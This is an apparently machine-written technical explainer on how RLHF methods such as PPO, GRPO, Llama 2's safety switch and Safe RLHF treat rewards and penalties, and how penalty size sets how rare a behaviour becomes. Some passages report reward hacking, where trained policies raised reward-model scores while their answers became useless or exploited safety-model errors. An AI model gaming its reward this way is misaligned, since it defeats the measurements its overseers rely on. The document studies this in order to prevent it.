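# How RLHF treats penalties and rewards differently, and what that does to the trained model

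## Rewards, penalties and the sign of an update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

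Raising an answer's probability differs from lowering it in more than sign. An update that raises the probability has a target, the answer itself, and a ceiling at probability one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the reverse objective has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever, and no target, because a low score for one answer does not determine which others should replace it. The designers of a training run add further differences when they decide how heavily to penalise a harmful answer or how much weight to give failures. However, the sign of the reward does not determine whether an update raises or lowers an answer's probability.

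### The training loop

The language model being trained is the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the policy generates a response to a prompt from a dataset and the reward model scores it. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, computes the probability of the same response. The training code combines the score with a comparison of the two models' probabilities to get a single reward. It then subtracts a reference value (the baseline) and uses the difference (the advantage) to set the direction and size of the update. The loop repeats with new batches of prompts, often thousands or millions of times.

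The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) applies the reward model's score to the last token of the response (a token is a word or piece of a word) and penalises every token by β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward, although the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative. OpenAI used the penalty in InstructGPT to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy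 can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

The update itself follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters and J(θ) its expected reward, which training is meant to increase. A prompt x comes from the dataset 𝒟, and the policy π<sub>θ</sub> generates a response y to it. R(x, y) is the reward and b(x) is the baseline for that prompt, so the bracket R − b is the advantage. The last factor, ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more probable. 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and responses. The training code estimates this average from a batch, then moves θ a small step along the result.

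The direction of an update depends only on the sign of the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative advantage makes it less probable, and a response with zero advantage has no effect.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and this sum equals 𝔼[∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)]. Multiplying it by the baseline still gives zero. The baseline is useful because it reduces noise. If every reward lies between 7 and 9, an update without a baseline pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and the difference between a reward of 7 and a reward of 9 shows only after these pushes have cancelled out over many samples.

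### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) dates from 2017 and, according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), remains a popular default for RLHF. Its baseline comes from a separate model called the value function, usually another large language model, which learns to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Each token therefore gets its own advantage. PPO also typically takes one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the responses, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push that ratio too far from 1.

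Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of the i-th response, G the size of the group and std the standard deviation of its rewards. All tokens of a response share the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, but it usually subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective, where PPO takes it out of the reward before computing advantages.

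GRPO became popular for training with verifiable rewards, which, unlike RLHF, uses no learned reward model. Responses are checked against a unit test or a known answer, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. A learned reward model gives graded scores to any text, including text that can't be checked this way, but it can make errors that the policy learns to exploit. Lambert notes that many practitioners turn off the KL penalty when training with verifiable rewards.

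### Why a penalty is not simply a negative number

Suppose the policy produces four responses to one prompt, three acceptable and one bad. One scheme scores each acceptable response 1 and the bad one 0. Another scores each acceptable response 0 and the bad one −1. The first scheme seems only to reward, and the second only to penalize.

| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation |
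|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, −1 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, −10 | +2.5, +2.5, +2.5, −7.5 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

The first two rows give identical updates. A response is "penalised", meaning that training lowers its probability, when it scores below the baseline. The third row shows a problem for anyone who sets penalties by hand. When only the mean is subtracted, a penalty ten times larger gives an update ten times larger, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) observes that GRPO's advantages stay the same under any shift or rescaling of the rewards, and that in a group of two they depend only on which response scored higher.

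The size of a penalty matters again when the other responses' rewards differ, and it then affects those responses too. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.125, so the third response is below the mean and becomes less probable. If the penalty on the fourth response rises from 1 to 10, the mean drops to −2.125 and the third response becomes more probable, even though neither it nor its reward has changed. If all four responses receive the same penalty, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

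Training a reward model on comparisons fixes only the differences between its scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* notes that reward models from different training setups can have very different output ranges. This matters when someone mixes a hand-set number with learned scores. In one common case that Lambert describes, a response that hits the length limit before it is finished gets a fixed penalty instead of a score. If the reward model's scores for a prompt are around −3, a penalty of −1 is the best result available for that prompt.

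### When a constant shift does matter

Adding the same number to every reward does not change the update in the example above, because the group mean rises by the same amount. In four other situations, a constant shift does change the update, or a shift that looks constant is not actually constant.

Without a baseline, or with a fixed one, adding a constant to every reward still leaves the average update the same but changes the individual updates. With no baseline, rewards of (1, 1, 1, 0) push the three good responses up and give no update for the bad one, whereas (0, 0, 0, −1) push the bad one down and give no update for the others. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the general weights for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share p of responses succeeds and the baseline is a constant C, successes carry a total weight of (1 − C)p and failures C(1 − p). At p = 0.75,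 moving C from 0 to 1 changes the weight on successes from 0.75 to 0 and the weight on failures from 0 to 0.25. With infinitely many samples, both baselines would give the same update, but real batches are small, and a run that learns only from its successes can develop quite differently from one that learns only from its failures.

A nonlinear transformation of the reward breaks the equivalence if it is applied before the baseline is subtracted. Raising every negative reward to zero, for example, leaves (1, 1, 1, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 0, 0, −1) into four zeros, which give the model nothing to learn from.

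The argument for baselines relies on the gradients of log π<sub>θ</sub> averaging to zero over the policy's own responses. They generally do not average to zero over off-policy data, meaning responses from a policy other than the one being updated. Adding a constant c to every reward then adds a pull of strength c towards imitating the data, or away from it if c is negative. Weighting each response by its full probability ratio makes the average zero again, but that ratio is a product over all tokens and can span several orders of magnitude for long responses, so practitioners truncate or clip it. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the average update then depends on constant shifts again. Subtracting the group mean still cancels a constant added to every reward, but with per-token ratios it leaves a bias, which Han and Hu remove by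 also centring the gradient term at each token. Much nominally on-policy training is slightly off-policy, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them often assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical parameters.

The last case is a per-token penalty. In a game with a fixed number of moves, a constant penalty per move has the same total in every play, so it cancels out of the advantages. A language model's response ends when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token, so the total penalty depends on the policy. Suppose two responses are both correct and receive a reward of 1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 300. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, their totals are 0.9 and 0.7, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, and training favours the shorter response. GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation,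 which turns them into +1 and −1, the same values that a correct and an incorrect response would have received. When both responses are correct, a small penalty meant only as a tie-breaker therefore has as much weight as correctness would.

### Changing the optimum and changing the path

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given reward and β, this objective has an optimal policy. Asymmetries between reward and penalty fall into two groups, depending on whether they change that policy.

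Changing the penalty weight or the threshold at which a penalty starts to apply changes the policy a perfect optimiser would reach, and so in general does a nonlinear transformation of the reward. The baseline, the clipping rule and the weights on individual samples leave the stated reward alone but change the path training takes. A rough test is to imagine training on unlimited fresh responses from the current policy until nothing changes any more. If an asymmetry between rewards and penalties would still affect the result, it changes the optimum; otherwise it affects only the path. Path effects still matter because real runs stop early, use finite samples and share parameters across all prompts, so two runs with the same optimum can produce noticeably different models.

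Vojnovic and Yun show that, in large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation divides a prompt's reward term by the spread σ of its rewards but leaves the KL term unchanged, which amounts to multiplying β by σ for that prompt. If half the responses succeed, σ is 0.5. If one in a hundred fails, σ is about 0.1, and the KL penalty counts for a fifth as much against the reward as in the first case. Training therefore settles on a different policy from the one RLHF's stated objective would select, whereas subtracting the mean alone keeps the reward term of that objective intact. The value of the division is disputed. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) cites work in which it biases the objective without improving results, while *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* cites repeated observations that it stabilises training and makes better use of samples. The bias is hard to deny where there is a KL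 penalty. Where there is none, and the policy can treat each prompt separately, the division only changes how fast the policy learns from each prompt.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) finds that on off-policy data, a constant offset in the baseline not only reduces noise but also changes what the policy learns, by making the learner conservative about responses that the data cover thinly.

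Sample weights are the hardest to classify, because whether they change the training objective depends on the rewards. Decugis and colleagues note that the "advantages" in current methods rarely match the textbook definition and are really weights on successes and failures, which they say reshape the objective. That claim is too strong for a single prompt with rewards of 1 and 0. A weight of w<sub>S</sub> on successes and −w<sub>F</sub> on failures equals (w<sub>S</sub> + w<sub>F</sub>) times the reward, minus the constant w<sub>F</sub>. On fresh samples, the constant drops out on average and the factor (w<sub>S</sub> + w<sub>F</sub>) only changes the step size, so doubling the weight on failures does not by itself change the objective. With graded scores from a reward model, the same doubling changes the relative gaps between scores, which can change the best policy under a KL penalty. Results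 about sample weights from mathematics and coding, where rewards are mostly 1 or 0, therefore do not automatically carry over to RLHF.

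## How the size of a penalty sets how rare a behaviour becomes

RLHF's usual objective implies a specific final frequency for a penalised behaviour, which depends on how often the reference model shows the behaviour and on the size of the penalty relative to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. This frequency is never zero. However, several common training methods change the effective size of a penalty before it reaches the policy, and some make the size irrelevant.

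### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, the policy π should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where r is the reward and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

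Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat this result as well known and describe the optimum as an exponential tilting of the original policy.

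Now suppose that some behaviour costs a penalty P and that all other responses to the prompt score alike. If p is the probability of the behaviour, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{-P/\beta}\;\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A penalty of size P multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(−P/β). This factor is always above zero, and a language model gives every possible response some probability, so no finite penalty removes the behaviour completely.

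If the reference model shows a behaviour in 5% of its responses, with β = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the factor is exp(−5), or about 0.0067, and the behaviour falls to about 0.035%. If the reward model also scores these responses 0.4 higher than the others, perhaps because they sound more confident, the net penalty is only 0.1. The factor is then exp(−1), and the behaviour falls only to about 1.9%, more than fifty times as common as without the extra reward. If the reward model scores them 0.6 higher, the behaviour rises to about 12.5% despite the penalty.

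At β = 0.1, every 0.23 of penalty divides the odds of a behaviour by ten, so a net penalty of about 1.1 reduces it from 5% to one in a million. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the behaviour from 5% to 0.035% at β = 0.1, but only to 0.43% at β = 0.2. If the reference model shows the behaviour 90% of the time on a prompt, the same penalty at β = 0.1 leaves it at 5.7%. The behaviour can therefore be rare on average across prompts but still frequent on a few of them.

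Assuming that responses score alike overstates how much a penalty reduces violations. When scores vary, the optimal rate depends on the average of exp(r/β), not the average of r, so the highest-scoring violations make up most of those that remain. Suppose half of the violating responses have a net penalty of 0.5 and the other half a net penalty of 0.1. Using their average penalty of 0.3 would give a final rate of 0.26%. The actual optimum is about 1%, and 98% of the remaining violations come from the half with the smaller penalty.

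Without a KL penalty, β is effectively zero, and the optimal policy never shows a behaviour that carries a net penalty, however small. The size of the penalty then matters only when it competes with another reward. Real runs stop short of the optimum, with or without a KL penalty. At a rate of 0.035%, the behaviour appears in only about one in 350 groups of eight sampled responses, so training rarely has an example to penalise.

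### Fixed penalty weights

Designers often compute the penalty by multiplying a cost model's score by a weight w, then subtract it from the reward. This multiplies the probability of a response with cost c by exp(−wc/β), relative to a response with the same reward and no cost. Doubling the weight squares this factor. For c = 1 and β = 0.1, it falls from 0.0067 at w = 0.5 to 0.000045 at w = 1. The weight stays fixed, whereas constrained methods adjust their multipliers until harm meets a limit.

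A weighted sum also lets a very good score on one measure offset a bad score on another. Wang and colleagues compare two responses on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on both properties, while the second beats it with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, both responses have the same total, so training does not favour the balanced one. Giving the weak property more weight would favour the balanced response here, but the same trade-off would reappear at some other combination of scores.

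### What group normalisation does to penalty size

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of a lone penalty, as in the earlier group of four. If seven of eight responses score the same and one scores P lower, the penalised response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, whatever P is. Doubling P would square the factor in the optimum above, but it doesn't change GRPO's update to the policy.

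In real groups, rewards vary among the acceptable responses, so a larger penalty does have an effect, but mostly on those responses rather than on the violation. Suppose seven acceptable responses have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the eighth response is a violation.

| Reward of the violation | Advantage of the violation | Worst acceptable response | Best acceptable response | Gap between best and worst |
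|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.24 | −0.53 | +1.17 | 1.71 |
| −10 | −2.64 | +0.23 | +0.52 | 0.29 |

The larger penalty strengthens the push against the violation by less than a fifth, because no response in a group of eight can have an advantage below −2.65. Its main effect is to weaken the signal about quality, since the gap between the best and worst acceptable responses shrinks from 1.71 standard deviations to 0.29. All seven acceptable responses now have positive advantages, so training reinforces even the worst of them.

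Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) uses group normalisation for mathematics, but for RLHF it uses a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. In the example, the larger penalty then moves the violation's advantage from −1.5 to −10.5, while the gap between the best and worst acceptable responses stays at 1.14. But one heavily penalised response can then dominate the update.

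### Normalising each reward separately

When a reward is the sum of several components, the one that varies most within the group has the most influence. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music notation into programs, notes that such a component can dominate the advantage even when the others have substantial weight. A rare but huge penalty is one such component.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes a related loss of information. Suppose a task has two rewards of 0 or 1 and the policy produces two responses. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. The paper's method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), first normalises each reward separately within the group, then multiplies each result by that reward's weight and adds them up. At this point, a response that earned both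 rewards has twice the advantage of a response that earned only one. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

Normalising quality and the penalty separately would protect the quality signal in the group of eight. Suppose the violation has a quality score of 0.5 and a separate penalty brings its total down to −1 or −10. In both cases, the best and worst acceptable responses differ by 3.2 standard deviations in quality, and the penalty contributes −2.65 to the violation and +0.38 to each of the others. The size of the penalty no longer matters, and the weight applied after normalisation sets how much the penalty counts. This is a drawback when violations differ in severity, because in a group with a single violation, a penalty of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 10.

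Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, where automatic checks supply the rewards. On tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The correctness reward in that task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the difference in scale may have contributed. This suggests that simply removing the division is risky when rewards have different ranges.

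Changing the reward weights had little effect. In mathematics, the policy earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Overlong answers clearly increased only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues think this is because brevity is easier to learn than correctness, so the policy maximises it almost regardless of its weight. There may be another reason. With little or no KL penalty, the optimal policy is both brief and correct wherever it can be, at any positive weight, so the weight matters only for problems where the two conflict.

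Letting only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were overlong. An RLHF designer could similarly withhold credit for helpfulness from any response that a harm classifier flags, although these experiments did not test that.

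### Penalties that flip the sign of an advantage

A secondary penalty can push a good response's reward below the baseline, and training then makes that response less likely. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, where they tried to shorten the answers of models that reason at length about mathematics. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeded the maximum length. Correct answers also lost reward if they were longer than the other correct answers in their group, and gained some if they were shorter.

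With their settings, a group of seven correct answers and one wrong answer has a mean reward of 0.875. A correct answer that is one standard deviation longer than the average correct answer scores 0.85, which is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. Training can also make wrong answers more likely. If four answers are wrong and four exceed the maximum length, the mean is −0.5, and the wrong answers get an advantage of +1 because the over-length answers scored lower.

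After normalisation, the fix raises any correct answer's advantage to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group and lowers any wrong answer's positive advantage to zero. Long correct answers still gain less than short ones, so some pressure towards brevity remains. Unlike a baseline, the correction depends on the response itself, so it doesn't cancel out on average and changes the objective. That seems acceptable here because the designer never wanted to trade correctness for length.

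Tan and colleagues show a training curve in which the length penalty lowers accuracy without this fix. Their final results are harder to attribute to the fix, since the full method, DEPO, also reduces the weight on redundant reasoning after the model has found the answer. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO cut the average answer from 7,591 to 4,656 tokens and raised accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks from 69.3% to 71.1%. Plain GRPO reached 71.3% with answers of 7,263 tokens. The share of overlong outputs was 10.7% under GRPO and about 0.1% under DEPO. On the two hardest benchmarks, however, DEPO scored two to three percentage points below GRPO.

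The experiments cover only mathematics and two models, but the arithmetic applies to any group baseline. In RLHF, a penalty on length or formatting can push a helpful answer's reward below the group mean. The fix is harder to apply there because it depends on knowing which answers are correct, and a learned reward model gives only graded scores. Someone would first have to choose a cut-off score above which an answer counts as correct.

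Giving the length reward only to correct answers does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose six short correct answers each get a reward of 2, one long correct answer gets 1, and one wrong answer gets 0. The mean reward is 1.625, so the long correct answer still gets a negative advantage.

### Clipping and saturating the reward

A designer can also limit rewards and penalties before they reach the policy. Reward clipping lowers scores above an upper limit to that limit and raises scores below a lower limit to that limit, which caps the penalty. (PPO's clipping of the probability ratio is a different operation.) If clipping reduces the penalty of 0.5 in the worked example to 0.3, the behaviour settles at 0.26% instead of 0.035%. Clipping also gives a bad response and a disastrous one the same reward if both score below the lower limit.

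Clipping the advantage can weaken penalties more than rewards, even when the limits are symmetric. The analysis of sample weights by Decugis and colleagues includes a symmetric clip, which limits advantages to the range from −c to c. With seven successes scored 1 and one failure scored 0, subtracting the mean gives each success an advantage of +0.125 and the failure −0.875. Setting c to 0.5 leaves the successes unchanged and cuts the push against the failure by over 40%. The clip reduces the advantage of whichever outcome is rare, and late in training that is usually the penalised behaviour.

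Saturating transformations flatten the reward gradually. Wang and colleagues subtract a reference score from the reward and apply the logarithm of the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference as Reward (PAR), which subtracts the score of a reference model's response and applies the sigmoid itself. Both transformations flatten very high scores, but only the sigmoid also flattens very low ones.

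| Score relative to the reference score | Clipped at −1 and 1 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1 | −6.00 | 0.002 |
| −3 | −1 | −3.05 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| +3 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.953 |
| +6 | 1 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

The log-sigmoid keeps almost the full distance between a bad response at −3 and a terrible one at −6, while the sigmoid nearly erases it. At β = 0.1, the optimum under the sigmoid suppresses the terrible response only about a third more than the bad one. The sigmoid also caps the penalty at 0.5, measured from a response that scores the same as the reference. This is the same size as the penalty in the worked example. Fu and colleagues used a much smaller β of 0.005, at which even a loss of 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(−100). The cap therefore has little effect on the optimum in their experiments, but it would matter in a run with a strong KL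 penalty.

Flattening the top of the reward keeps training from amplifying tiny differences between good responses. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat the reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. People would hardly notice the difference, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet with β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by ten. The log-sigmoid reduces that factor to 1.01. In their earlier case of two properties, summing log-sigmoid scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because an excellent score on one property no longer makes up for a weak score on the other.

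The reference score must be set for each prompt, because a learned reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and a nonlinear transformation is sensitive to it. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores, and for harmlessness they used the scores of variants of "I can't answer that". In their helpfulness tests, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference score did worse than using the raw reward.

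A third transformation adjusts bad and good scores independently. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) multiply scores below a threshold by a penalty factor and flatten scores above it. Their best setting for harmlessness used a threshold of 0, a penalty factor of 2 and a logarithm above the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0 has the weakness just described.

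### Measured effects

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty. Two separate evaluator models gave the log-sigmoid higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the original model. The log-sigmoid produced fewer very low and very high scores. Models trained with it also relied less on habits that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

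Fu and colleagues compared more methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, also with PPO, after one pass through the training prompts. A language model judged each trained policy against the model from before reinforcement learning. The scores are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
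| Running mean subtracted, then divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score (PAR) | 70.8% |

The first three policies had ended up reward hacking, with their scores from the reward model rising while their answers became useless. Clipping failed in this form, but a fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce hacking in a separate experiment, and so did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. Clipping probably failed because its range moved with the running mean. The limit rose with the policy's scores, so the policy still had an incentive to raise them.

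The log-sigmoid did much better than the raw score but ended slightly below the starting model, a weaker result than in the 2024 experiments. The two studies used different models, data and KL penalties, so comparing them does not show that flattening the bottom of the scale is better in general. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the value function, which learns poorly from extreme rewards. Consistent with this, PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no value function. On Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score, while PAR ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%. They also report that PAR hardly improves a run's best checkpoint and mainly makes it less important to stop at the right moment.

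Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their transformation on another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On harmlessness, an automated judge preferred it to the plain sum of rewards in 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, and in 61% when ties counted as half, which implies that more than half of the comparisons were ties. Helpfulness stayed about level, at 52%. When they removed the penalty factor but kept the flattening, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model began to evade questions. This is odd, since a lighter penalty on harm should make a model evade less. Flattening the good scores may have changed the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

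These experiments show that limiting high rewards can prevent a collapse. None of them measured how often a specific rare and serious behaviour occurred after training, so they do not show that a penalty of a given size makes a harmful behaviour as rare as the formula predicts. In theory, a bounded quality score combined with a separate penalty has a clear advantage for controlling that rarity. If quality always lies between 0 and 1, a penalty above 1 puts every detected violation below every acceptable response. With β = 0.1 and a penalty of 1.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of a detected violation by at most exp(−5), the same factor as in the worked example, but without assuming that all responses score alike. Raw scores have no upper limit, so no fixed penalty can guarantee such a limit on the odds. The guarantee also requires a training algorithm that preserves the size of the penalty,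 which GRPO's normalisation does not.

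## Safety thresholds and limits on average harm

A fixed penalty weight only indirectly controls how often a harmful behaviour occurs. A designer may prefer to specify how much harm is acceptable and train a policy to stay within that limit. Three methods take this approach.

| Device | What it compares with the limit | Within the limit | Past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Safety score of one response | Only helpfulness counts | Only safety counts |
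| Limit on average cost | Average cost over prompts and responses | The penalty weight falls | The penalty weight rises |
| Rectified penalty | Usually the average cost | Only helpfulness counts | Cost also counts, at a fixed weight |

"Rectified" means that the penalty is zero up to the limit and grows from there.

### A switch at a safety score

Meta used a switch to train its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They separated the two because a helpful answer can be unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. During PPO, the two scores combined as follows:

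$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R<sub>s</sub> is the safety score and R<sub>h</sub> the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The training code then applied the logit, ln(R/(1 − R)), rescaled the results to a standard mean and spread, and subtracted the KL penalty.

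On tagged prompts, only the safety score ever counts, so the threshold has no effect. Helpfulness earns nothing there, and a flat refusal can be the best-paid answer. The threshold matters on untagged prompts:

| Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined reward | After the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

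Below the safety threshold, the policy can increase its reward only by becoming safer. Once a response passes the threshold, making it safer adds no reward, so a response that barely passes gets the same reward as one that is almost certainly safe.

A small error near the safety threshold has a large effect on the reward. If the safety model scores a harmless, helpful response at 0.14 instead of 0.16, the reward drops by 4.0 on the logit scale. If the reward were the sum of the two logits, the same error would lower it by only 0.16. An error in the other direction gives a harmful response full credit for its helpfulness.

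With the switch, some unsafe responses also get a higher reward than some safe ones. The response in the first row fails the safety threshold but gets a higher reward than the safe, useless response in the last row.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses (recall 0.55). The other 45% scored above it and, on an untagged prompt, would be rewarded for helpfulness alone.

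The precision is probably lower on ordinary prompts. Unsafe responses made up about 44% of Meta's safety data. If the test set had the same mix, the two figures imply that about 5% of safe responses also scored below the threshold. If the error rates were the same on prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe, fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be unsafe.

Training can also lower the recall. A harmful answer that scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets the same reward as an equally helpful harmless one, so PPO can train the policy to give harmful answers that the safety model overrates. Touvron and colleagues counteracted this by collecting new human comparisons from their latest models before each round of training.

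### A limit on average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) limits the average harm of the policy's responses instead of judging each response separately. Crowdworkers labeled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels pushed the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Without them, the zero point would have been arbitrary, as it is in an ordinary reward model, and a limit on the cost would have had no clear meaning.

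Dai and colleagues initially state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

R is the reward, C the cost and −d the limit. To enforce the limit, they subtract λJ<sub>C</sub> from the average reward. The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes during training:

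1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The training code updates a moving average of the costs and adds d, which gives an estimate of J<sub>C</sub>.
3. PPO updates the policy using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, all divided by 1 + λ.
4. The code then updates the multiplier by ln λ<sub>new</sub> = ln λ + αλJ<sub>C</sub>, where α is a learning rate.

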